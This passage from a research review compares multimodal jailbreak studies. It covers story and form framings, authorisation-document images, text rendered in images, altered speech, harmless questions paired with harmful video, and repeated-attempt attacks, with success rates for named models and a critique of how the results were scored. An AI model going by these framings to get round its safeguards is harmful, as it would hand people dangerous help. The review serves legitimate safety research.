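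The disguised-text attack therefore has the highest average success rate, while the attack with distracting pictures has the highest minimum. Typed requests with no attack succeeded 0.3% to 8.6% of the time, and adding a harmless photo changed this by about two points at most, so the attacks clearly raise the success rate. But these results don't show that disguise or distraction was responsible, because each attack also replaces the typed request with its own wording. The gain reflects the combined effect of the image and the wording.

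### Six framings on sixteen models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, got around this by testing every combination of four factors. They collected 272 harmful requests in nine areas, and put each into six framings: a story, an academic analysis, a form to complete, a piece of code, a system role, and a safety rationale. They paired each framed request with five kinds of picture, showing a danger, a work scene, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document. They also delivered each request in two ways, as typed text and as text rendered in an image, which they call the carrier. The total is

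272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases

All 16 models answered every case. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more, meaning help that someone could act on, counted as a success.

Each framing's average covers the same requests, pictures and carriers, so differences between framings can't come from easier requests. The table gives success rates in percent, with averages calculated from the published figures for each model.

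| Framing | Average of 16 models | GLM-4.6V | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Models on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 64.4 | 96.3 | 62.9 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Form to complete | 60.0 | 93.9 | 50.9 | 32.1 | 8.8 | 5 |
| Academic analysis | 57.3 | 84.7 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Code | 37.4 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Safety rationale | 31.7 | 33.7 | 19.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0 |
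| System role | 23.0 | 79.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The best and worst framings differ by 41 percentage points on average. The gap is around 90 points on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which almost never answer requests in one framing but answer about 90% of them in another.

This is also a fairer test of transfer than most, because every model got the same prompts and the same number of tries. The best framing on every model was one of the same three, so the kind of framing that works carries over to some extent, but its success rate does not. The story framing did best on half the models but succeeded in 0.4% of cases on GPT-5, and the best framing on GPT-5 did far worse than the worst one on GLM-4.6V.

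The choice of model mattered more than any framing. The average success rate across all cases ranged from 2.17% on GPT-5 to 78.38% on GLM-4.6V. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-Plus, two models from the same family, were 42 points apart (19.84% and 62.02%).

Wang and colleagues used a single template for each framing, so the 64% is for one particular story template, and another might move the story framing up or down the table. On 14 of the 16 models, the easiest and hardest individual requests were further apart than the best and worst framings, although Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation. This is partly because the extremes of 272 requests with 60 answers each will naturally be further apart than the extremes of six framings with 2,720 answers each. The gap between areas of harm is smaller than the gap between framings, at about 31 points, from 57% for cyber abuse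 to 27% for sexual content.

### The picture as context and the picture as carrier

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the context pictures with controls. With no context picture, the models gave harmful help in 34.77% of cases. Pictures that fit the request raised this rate by 12.96 percentage points for an authorisation document, 10.47 for an identity credential, 10.10 for a work scene, 8.83 for a professional role and 8.45 for a danger scene. The control pictures had little effect on average, with a blank image adding 2.19 points, random noise 0.76 and a nature photo 0.72.

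Most of the 12.96 points don't depend on authority, because a picture of the danger itself adds 8.45. The document adds about 4.5 more, and in the team's main results the difference between the two kinds of picture averages only about 1.5. The team nevertheless emphasises authority, and suggests that models rely too much on documents that make a request look legitimate. The document was the most effective picture on eight models but the least effective of the five on Gemini 3 Flash. Documents and credentials also contain writing, which may clarify the request as well as lend it authority.

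Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal representations of one model, Gemma 3 12B. Its representations of cases with a document and cases with a danger scene moved apart in the later layers. The direction of this shift, which they estimated from one set of cases, held for new cases and in every area of harm. But a printed form and a dangerous scene look quite different, so a model would probably represent them differently whether or not it was about to refuse. The team didn't test whether changing the representations would change refusals.

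The controls' small averages may also hide larger effects on particular models. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals depend on whether a request comes with an image, and on image properties unrelated to the request. That study also counts refusals of harmless requests. MMJailBench doesn't, so it's unclear from its results whether an image that fits the request makes a model less cautious about harm or more willing to answer anything.

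Moving the request itself into an image lowered success. Typed requests succeeded 50.70% of the time and rendered ones 40.59%. Some rendered requests may have failed only because the model couldn't read them, so the team also calculated a rate that leaves out inputs the model didn't understand:

corrected rate = successes / (answers − misunderstood inputs)

GPT-5 marked 4.14% of the rendered requests as misunderstood, which gives

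40.59 / (1 − 0.0414) = 42.34%

The same correction raises the success rate for typed requests only from 50.70% to 50.89%, because models misunderstood just 0.37% of them. The gap between typed and rendered requests shrinks from 10.1 points to about 8.5. Even if every misunderstood rendered request had succeeded, the rate for rendered requests would have been 44.73% (40.59 + 4.14), still about six points below typed text.

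The correction is rough. It catches answers that only copy out the picture or miss the point, but it can overlook cases where a model misreads a few words and gives a relevant but less useful answer. The judge agreed with human experts on 96.3% of these labels, and its 3.7% error rate is almost as large as the share it was used to measure.

The effect of the carrier also varies widely between models. Switching between typed and rendered text changed the success rate by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 on Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 on Gemini 3 Flash, but by less than two points on four other models. The team doesn't report which carrier did better on each model, but the overall average is only possible if typed text did better on those three and rendered text did better on at least two of the rest. The misreading rate is also an average across models, so if most of the misreadings came from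 LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, poor reading could explain most of that model's gap.

This matches Cisco's finding that typed prompts succeeded more often than pictures of the same prompts on GPT-4o and Claude. It doesn't fit the idea that safety training on text fails to cover the same words in an image. Since FigStep appeared, developers may have closed some of that gap by training on requests rendered as images, though MMJailBench can't show this.

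### Testing one property of the image at a time

Pictures can differ in several properties at once, so Chen and colleagues tried to separate the properties' effects. They kept the harmful instruction identical. Before showing each picture to a model, they measured its amount of fine detail, how many pictures it combined, whether those were photos, noise or generated scenes, and how closely the whole related to the request. They attributed a difference in success to a property only if no other measured property changed.

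This rule exposed serious mistakes in the team's own early tests. One test compared composites of one, four and twelve pictures. When the team checked the files, they found that only the twelve-picture version included the text of the request, because the parts containing it came last. Success had risen with the number of pictures, from 0.3% to 4.8% to 30.7% on GPT-4o and from 11.8% to 21.1% to 82.1% on GLM, which seemed to confirm that complicated composites distract a model from safety. The smaller composites had mostly failed because the request was missing. A second version, which kept the total image size fixed, had the same flaw.

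They then kept the text and layout fixed and surrounded the text with one, three or nine different pictures. Success rates were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4% on Gemma, and 18.5%, 20.8% and 22.0% on Qwen. The rise on Qwen could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25), so variety in the surrounding pictures had no detectable effect. The number of parts in the composite might still matter, but the team never ran a corrected test of that.

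The researchers could attribute an effect only to how closely the picture related to the request. They generated a scene to match each request, then swapped the scenes so that each request was paired with one made for a different request. The pictures' detail, layout and origin stayed the same. On Qwen, the success rate fell from 23.2% to 11.3%. The changes on the other four models ranged from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 4, and none was statistically significant.

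An unrelated harmful scene might lower success by alerting the model to a second danger, so the result could overstate how much a related scene helps. The reassignment gave 84% of the requests a scene from a different category of harm. When the team reassigned scenes only within a category, success still fell by 8.9 points. Ordinary photos had about the same success rate as the reassigned scenes, roughly 14%, which suggests that matching scenes helped rather than that mismatched scenes hurt. But photos differ from generated scenes in other ways, and the team didn't run the cleaner control with harmless generated scenes.

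The result also has statistical limits. Five of the team's 13 main tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests, including the relatedness test and its repeat within categories. The other three significant tests changed several properties at once. On a second set of 119 requests, success on Qwen fell by 6 points, but a set that small can reliably detect only falls of about 13 points or more.

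MMJailBench's result is consistent with this. Pictures that fit the request raised success by 8 to 13 points, while a nature photo raised it by less than one. The two studies don't conflict over the other four models, because Chen and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 to 10 points. A smaller effect on GPT-4o, Gemma or GLM could have gone undetected.

Incidental differences in image formatting had a larger effect than relatedness. On Gemma, the original version of the attack with distracting pictures succeeded on 60% of requests, while a version the team rebuilt with the same kind of photos succeeded on 41%. The original puts white borders around its photos, while the rebuilt version makes them square. The two versions also resize the photos differently, so borders alone may not account for the gap. None of the measured properties was meant to capture either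 difference. Two teams that programmed the same attack slightly differently could therefore get success rates 19 points apart, a larger difference than many published improvements.

The surrounding pictures also affected Gemma and Qwen differently. Qwen complied most with matching scenes and least with random noise, but Gemma complied most with noise (73%), then with matching scenes (66%), and least with ordinary photos (41%). An attacker who chose the pictures by testing on Gemma would therefore pick noise, the worst type for Qwen.

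Noise scored zero on Claude, but according to the team's logs, Anthropic's service returned an error or an empty answer to all 313 of those requests, so the score doesn't measure the model's own refusals. The service also blocked 41.5% of the requests with matching scenes and 4.2% of those with ordinary photos. Matching scenes succeeded less often than ordinary photos overall (22.0% against 31.6%), but more often when the blocked requests are left out (37.7% against 33.0%). Neither comparison is fair, because the blocked requests may not be typical. MMJailBench also tested its eight commercial models through the companies' interfaces, so some of their low scores may come from a provider's filters.

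### How much of a difference is scoring?

Chen and colleagues scored answers with StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed this method to replace judges that check only for refusals. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, from 1 to 5. The published method rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, which amounts to

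score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores (3 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. Without the rescaling, the lowest possible average would be 1, so every non-refusal would pass a threshold of 0.5.

The threshold for success matters too. Chen and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success, Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5, and the *STACK* paper on layered defences required a perfect score. An answer that scores exactly 0.5 therefore counts as a success in the first study and a failure in the other two.

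Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human raters on 1,361 answers from four models, using the median of five human ratings as the ground truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overrated answers by 0.484 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.012. The phrase search tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

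Later checks gave mixed results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods that all use the same underlying model. The two that agreed best with people, one of which was StrongREJECT, both break the verdict into smaller questions. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, on 6,442 answers checked by people, language-model judges did only slightly better than chance on average. It attributes this to developers validating judges on ordinary answers and then using them on the unusual answers that attacks produce.

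*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) gives each judge's precision and recall, measured against human labels. The measured success rate depends on both:

measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

If 40% of a set of answers were truly harmful, the specialised classifier in that study would label 46.7% of the set as harmful, because its recall was 0.974 and its precision was 0.835. The three general models used as judges had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65 and precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, so they would label between about 3% and about 30% of the same set as harmful.

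A judge that makes the same error in two conditions doesn't distort the difference between them:

measured difference = true difference + (judge's error in A − judge's error in B)

Judge errors can distort a comparison when they differ between the versions being compared. Chen and colleagues scored four versions of one attack with two StrongREJECT judges, and the judges' success rates differed by about 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.10. Switching judges could change the gap between two versions by as much as 0.16. The relatedness effect on Qwen was 0.119 with one judge and 0.208 with the other, so its direction seems fairly reliable but its size doesn't. The main judge agreed with a human annotator on 80% of 250 answers, many of which were picked because they were close calls.

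Results also vary by chance. When the team sent Gemma the same request twice, the verdict differed in 10% to 12% of cases. In one test, shrinking the text in the picture seemed to raise success on Gemma by 7 points (p = 0.003) with one answer per request, but by only 1 point (p = 0.36) with three. In a study of this size, a difference of less than about 10 points is therefore weak evidence that one attack works better than another, especially with one judge and one answer per request.

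MMJailBench has less random error because it is so large. A sample of 1,500 cases gave average success rates within 3.5 points of the full test. On the answers that human experts checked, GPT-5's judgments also gave a success rate within 0.3 points of theirs. But GPT-5 was one of the models tested, and the check isn't broken down by framing. The missing breakdown matters because *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that putting harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer flipped general models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. GPT-5 was told to ignore fictional and academic packaging, but it may still have made different errors on stories and forms because they look quite different. Those errors probably wouldn't account for a 41-point gap. The carrier effect is only 10 points, but answers to typed and rendered requests should look much alike, so the judge's errors there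 are more likely to cancel out.

### Which of the three features do these studies test?

Both studies mostly test the idea that changing a request's form while keeping its meaning gets it past safeguards, and their results support only part of it. Rendering a request as an image is the purest change of form, since every word stays the same, but it lowered success on average. The changes that helped most, framings and pictures that fit the request, also give the model a reason to treat the request as acceptable. This fits competing objectives, one of the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described, better than it fits gaps in safety training coverage.

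Disguise may still help on some models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FigStep's plainly rendered text never succeeded against GPT-4o, while disguised text succeeded more than 80% of the time. But the two attacks also used different accompanying words, and nobody has run a test that changes only the disguise. Because the studies tested models as their developers or providers offer them, they can't show whether changing the text's form fools a separate guard classifier, where it seems most likely to work.

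Neither study tests whether readable content transfers better than unreadable pixel changes. MMJailBench's noise image was ordinary noise, not optimised to cause a jailbreak, and Chen and colleagues left out gradient-optimised images because making them requires more access to the model.

The effect of specialised knowledge is also largely untested. In MMJailBench, attacks succeeded on 43% of weapons requests, 56% of hacking requests and 58% of fraud requests, compared with 46% overall, but these areas differ in severity and ambiguity as well as in how technical they are. Chen and colleagues' requests can't test it at all, because they come from StrongREJECT, whose questions Souly and colleagues chose so that anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

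## Do the same features appear in attacks through audio and video?

In the controlled image studies, putting a request into a picture lowered its success on average, while framings and pictures that fit the request raised it. Speech allows a similar test because a spoken request can use exactly the same words as a typed one.

### How speech and video enter a model

In older voice systems, one program transcribed the speech and a language model answered the transcript. Newer models take in the sound directly, and *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways they do this. Some use a speech encoder that produces continuous vectors, much as an image encoder does for a picture. Others convert the recording into units from a fixed list, which the language model processes like pieces of words. GLM-4-Voice, for example, makes one unit for every 0.08 seconds of audio. Video models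 usually sample frames, encode them like pictures, and may add the soundtrack.

When a system transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, a text filter can check the transcript. A model that processes audio directly produces no transcript, so a text filter misses the spoken request unless the developer transcribes it separately. A text filter also misses a request written inside an image unless the developer extracts the text.

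Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, argue that the better a model matches speech to text, the more reliably text jailbreaks will work when someone reads them aloud. They compare the internal representations of a typed prompt and its spoken version. If the KL divergence between the two (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is at most δ, then

|P(unsafe answer to speech) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

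If a jailbreak succeeds 80% of the time as text and δ is 0.02, its text and spoken success rates can differ by at most √0.01, or 10 points. The spoken version therefore succeeds at least 70% of the time. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, so the spoken version could succeed at any rate.

The limit applies in both directions, so refusals should carry over to speech, and a model with well-matched representations should be about as safe in speech as in text. The result covers only the model's own answers, though, and a separate text filter can still miss the spoken version of a request.

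### The study behind the three features

The claim about three shared features comes from *Beyond Text*, an October 2025 study by the security company Enkrypt AI. Its 1,900 prompts consist of 190 typed prompts, 570 images and 1,140 recordings. They cover general harm, the sexual exploitation of children, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team tested images on two Llama 4 models, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o, and recordings on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o. The changes to the images and recordings were simple, and people could still understand the content.

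On weapons requests, the best image method succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 4, but the highest rates on GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o were only 17% to 24%. Unaltered synthetic speech succeeded on 25% of these requests with GPT-4o's audio version and 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With simple changes to the sound, the rate rose to 74% on GPT-4o's audio version and was 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On general harm requests, most audio methods succeeded less than 10% of the time.

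The paper concludes that its best methods exceed 70% on weapons requests "across all models", but its own figures for GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o contradict this. It also describes Gemini as weak against audio attacks but resistant to image attacks, although its list of image models includes no Gemini model. Some of the rates are based on few prompts. Each audio method had about 30 exploitation prompts, so the highest audio rate for exploitation, 63.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is 19 successes.

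Within the audio version of GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 25% to 74%, which suggests that altering the sound mattered more than switching to speech. The paper emphasises the rise from 0% on typed prompts to 74% on recordings, but this is weaker evidence because it seems to compare two versions of the model.

### The same request, typed and spoken

Peng and colleagues gave 12 models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech. The average success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech. The gap was much larger for LLaMA-Omni, which gave harmful help with 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. The rates were nearly the same in text and speech for Qwen2-Audio (6.9% and 7.3%) and GLM-4-Voice (18.7% and 19.5%).

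The models' internal representations fit Chen, Yu and colleagues' argument. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests were separate when typed but fell into one cluster when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they were separate in both forms. Peng and colleagues favour models that convert sound into discrete units, like GLM-4-Voice, but Qwen2-Audio uses a continuous encoder and did just as well. How developers train the model may therefore matter more than the type of encoder.

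Newer models are fairly consistent on openly harmful requests. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models tested refused more than 91% of them. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests as text and 92.1% as clean speech. Jailbreaks spread over several turns pushed refusals of typed requests below 15% for most models, while refusals of spoken requests stayed somewhat higher. Gemini 3 Pro was less consistent with private data. When users asked it to repeat or save credentials such as account numbers, it leaked them 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clean speech.

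In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) used real voices in five languages and found that models were least safe with spoken requests. Across eight models, 10% to 44% of answers to these requests were harmful or borderline. Each spoken request combined a recorded statement with a written follow-up question, so the wording differed from the text-only condition.

In another comparison, they sent the same written request alone and with a recording of silence or background noise. The mere presence of a recording raised the rate of harmful or borderline answers on most of the open models, by up to 20 points on Voxtral. Savoldi and colleagues also found that only 11 of 38 speech models had published safety tests, so developers may not know how common this effect is.

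### Twenty-four forms of one request

The widest comparison is Pan, Fu and colleagues' *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests 11 models on 972 requests, each put into 24 forms. Some forms use text, images, audio or video alone, and others combine them. Like MMJailBench's corrected rate, its conditional success rate leaves out misunderstood inputs, counting only those the model could correctly describe when asked. Models understand different requests in different forms, so the rates don't cover exactly the same requests. The table gives the average conditional success rate, in percent, for six of the models.

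| Model | One kind of input | Text plus one other kind | Text, sound, and images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 25.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

Most models did worse when more kinds of input were combined, even though the benchmark contains no deliberate jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little, so the decline isn't inevitable. The three Gemini models were almost equally safe with one kind of input and differed clearly only when inputs were combined.

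Pan and colleagues also score each model's consistency as e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of its safety scores over the 24 forms. Unified-IO 2 came first with 0.83, because it was about equally unsafe in every form. The underlying safety score combines the success rate S and the refusal rate R:

safety score = (1 − S)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

For Gemini 3 Pro with all inputs combined, the published rates (S = 0.275, R = 0.635) give a score of 0.64, but the published score is 0.75. Averaging over forms can't explain a difference that large, so the success rates are a better guide than the scores.

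A training experiment on MiniCPM-o 2.6 helps explain the inconsistency. Before extra training, the model's conditional success rate was 15.6% for typed requests, 49.8% for speech with text and 62.3% for rendered text with text. Safety training on a text-only dataset cut these rates to 5.7%, 26.8% and 40.5%, while training on a dataset of images and text cut them to 5.6%, 16.9% and 13.6%. Refusals learned from text carried over only partly to speech and rendered text, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The two datasets also differ in content and training method, so the mix of images and text may not account for all of the further reduction.

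### Video

The clearest finding on video is that models give harmful help much more often when the written question looks harmless and the video supplies the harm. In *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), Qwen-VL-Max gave harmful help in 25.4% of cases when the question was openly harmful and 78.3% when it looked harmless. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 28.9% to 64.1%. Models given images had the same trouble when the harm appeared only in the combination of picture and text.

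Newer open models still have this weakness. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that four of them refused only 4.7% to 28.8% of requests that paired an unsafe video with a harmless-looking question. A model can also respond safely without refusing, so these figures don't give the rate of harmful answers.

The models seem to have a way of refusing that could work on video. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) found that, in three models, the internal direction associated with refusing was nearly the same across kinds of input. In the refusal study, strengthening a signal taken from text raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe videos by 59.4 points with no video training data. Harmful video may fail to activate the refusals that text activates. A stronger signal could also make a model refuse harmless videos,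 so the rise doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm.

The evidence on video comes from few sources. *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of video safety, relies on three public benchmarks. One of them, Omni-SafetyBench, took 159 of its 972 requests from another, Video-SafetyBench. These results compare models on fixed requests, and none comes from an attack developed on one video model and then tried on another.

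### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

All these benchmarks can understate risk if they count only one attempt per request, because an attacker can try again. The table uses invented figures for three models that each give harmful help on 1% of single attempts, averaged over all requests. It shows the percentage of requests that succeed at least once.

| Invented model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
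|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance each time | 1 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| Half have a 2% chance, half never succeed | 1 | 9.1 | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single-attempt rate is identical in all three rows, so it can't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. That depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that, on real models, some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many succeeded rarely or not at all in 100 tries.

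Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent commercial models many random variations of each of 159 harmful requests, as text, images or audio, and stopped when one worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help with one of the 159 plain typed requests (0.6%) on a single attempt. The rate rose to 41% after 100 variations and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 87% with text and 56% with images after 7,200 variations, and its voice version reached 71% with audio.

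Success rose with the number of attempts N roughly as a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

A curve through the two Claude rates above has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, and gives about 62% after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves like this to the first 1,000 attempts, and their forecasts of the final rates were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They found the same curve shape in text, images and audio, but did not test video.

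The researchers also reviewed the flagged answers by hand. Manual review matters more as the number of attempts grows, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 tries. Resending a prompt that had worked produced harmful help only about 20% of the time, so each success was partly due to chance.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, each request has its own difficulty, and the average over easy and hard requests only resembles a power law. The exponent drifts as attempts increase, so a simple fit should become less reliable the further it extrapolates. Biroli tested this only with text, on five open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The tests mostly added noise directly to the models' input vectors, which an outside attacker can't do. Under either account, a single attempt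 isn't a good measure of risk.

### Which features hold up outside images?

There is fairly good evidence that content people can understand also helps audio attacks transfer between models. Chen, Yu and colleagues report that text jailbreaks converted to speech transferred well, and often did better than attacks designed specifically for audio. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) found that optimised audio transferred unevenly between open models. It never worked on GPT-4o-Audio when the attacker controlled the whole prompt, but it did in a scenario where the attacker had less control. The model's safeguards may explain the failures, whether or not people could understand the audio, and the two studies tested different requests.

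Comprehension limits speech attacks too. In Savoldi and colleagues' test, 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request.

The evidence for specialised knowledge is much weaker and comes mainly from *Beyond Text*, where weapons requests succeeded much more often than general ones. The team took its general requests from existing test sets but generated the weapons requests with its own pipeline, which also adds jailbreak framings such as fiction and role play, so the two sets differ in both subject and framing. Omni-SafetyBench has eight categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech, but none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

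The evidence that changing a request's form helps an attack is mixed for speech. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on ten open models. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, and requests set in a story succeeded 37.6% of the time. Trying many spoken versions of each request, varying features such as accent and emotion, raised the rate to 45.8%, though part of that gain comes from making repeated attempts. As with images, framing a request to seem acceptable helped far more than changing the medium alone.

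Speech can carry meaning that a transcript leaves out. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a child's voice to ask questions that are harmless from an adult, such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered every one as if an adult had asked. Text models that were given the same questions and told the speaker was a child responded appropriately up to 92.5% of the time. A filter that checks only the transcript would miss the risk in all of these questions.

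## What do these features cost the attacker?

An attacker who wants a jailbreak to work on many models would like it to have all three features, but they conflict. If a model can read a request easily, a safeguard probably can too, and a disguise strong enough to get past the safeguard may also keep the model from understanding the request. Disguises also cause models to make more mistakes, and specialised help is useful only if it is accurate.

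### Why more disguise isn't always better

The two conditions for evasion give a rough formula:

success = P(safeguard misses the request) × P(model understands it)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Request | Safeguard misses it | Model understands it | Success | Success if the safeguard understands as much as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moderately disguised | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.016 |
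| Heavily disguised | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

The heavy disguise gets past the safeguard twice as often as the moderate one but succeeds half as often, because the model can rarely make sense of it. The last column shows the success rate if the safeguard understands every request the model does and wrongly passes 2% of them, as it does with plain requests. That rate is 0.02 times the model's chance of understanding the request, so any disguise lowers the success rate.

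Multiplying the two chances assumes they are independent, which probably overstates the attacker's success rate. A disguise that confuses the safeguard on a request is likely to confuse the model on the same request. If the safeguard and the model fail together as often as possible, the moderate disguise succeeds 10% of the time and the heavy one never does.

In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 multimodal models on 3,801 image-text pairs, graded by how openly each part revealed the harm. Models generally refused less often as the text became more indirect. But when the text looked harmless, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% to 50.8% as the images became more innocent-looking. They suggest that attackers may do best with harmless-looking text and an image that still shows something dangerous. However, the most innocent images came largely from a different source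 than the rest, so some of the fall may be due to harder requests.

Timm and colleagues ran into the same limit when building their 1,500 jailbreaks. They applied at most one encoding or change of medium to each, because combining several tended to produce prompts that the model couldn't parse.

A confused model may still refuse. *Safety for Whom*, a 2026 benchmark for assistants that share the user's point of view, sorts responses by whether the model refused and whether it understood the harm. It reports that one model, Muse Spark, often refused harmful requests without understanding why they were harmful.

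Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, tried to show mathematically that success and stealth conflict. They used Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

P(failure) ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of possible harmful answers, H is the uncertainty in bits about which one the attacker wants, and I is how many bits the input conveys about it. With 16 equally likely answers, H is 4. If a disguised input conveys only 1 bit, the attack fails at least half the time, because (4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1/2.

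This shows that an attack can't work if the disguise destroys the request. The argument is less convincing about stealth, because an input can hide its meaning without losing any information, as a cipher does. Kao and colleagues link stealth to information by measuring how evenly random detail is spread across the picture, but a page covered in plainly worded text could also score as even.

### The jailbreak tax

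Getting an answer is different from getting a correct one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the difference with questions whose answers they could check. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. For another test, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training would trigger a refusal. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

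jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% right but only 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is the relative drop, 25%.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy the most, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it little. On reworded maths problems, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax, so an attacker can't pick the most useful jailbreak by success rate.

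Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the exercise at Anthropic with newer models and 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. The team tested each jailbreak on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the best way to ask.

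The table shows the average percentage of normal accuracy that three of the models lost, calculated from the published scores. The second column shows how many points models gained from reasoning before answering, with no jailbreak. A low gain means that the questions mostly test recall.

| Question set | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
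| WMDP Bio | 1.1 | 33.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| VCT Text | 7.5 | 31.7 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 31.1 | 17.3 | 24.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 39.5 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| Average | 11.5 | 33.1 | 11.8 | 7.7 |

Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every test set, largely because it often failed to decode the ciphers. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% on average, and most of that came from CloningScenarios. Without that set, the average would be 3.5%. The published CloningScenarios scores are all consistent with a test of 33 questions, so the large loss there may be partly chance.

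Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which is almost pure recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that decoding a complicated prompt uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over several steps. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time gets all ten right about 60% of the time, and at 90% per step this falls to 35%. To recall a fact, the model only has to decode the question and look up the answer.

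If this holds more generally, a jailbreak can leave much of a model's specialised knowledge intact even when it damages planning or calculation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only five question sets, which also differ in subject and length. The pattern is weaker for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which lost less on GPQA Diamond than on VCT Text.

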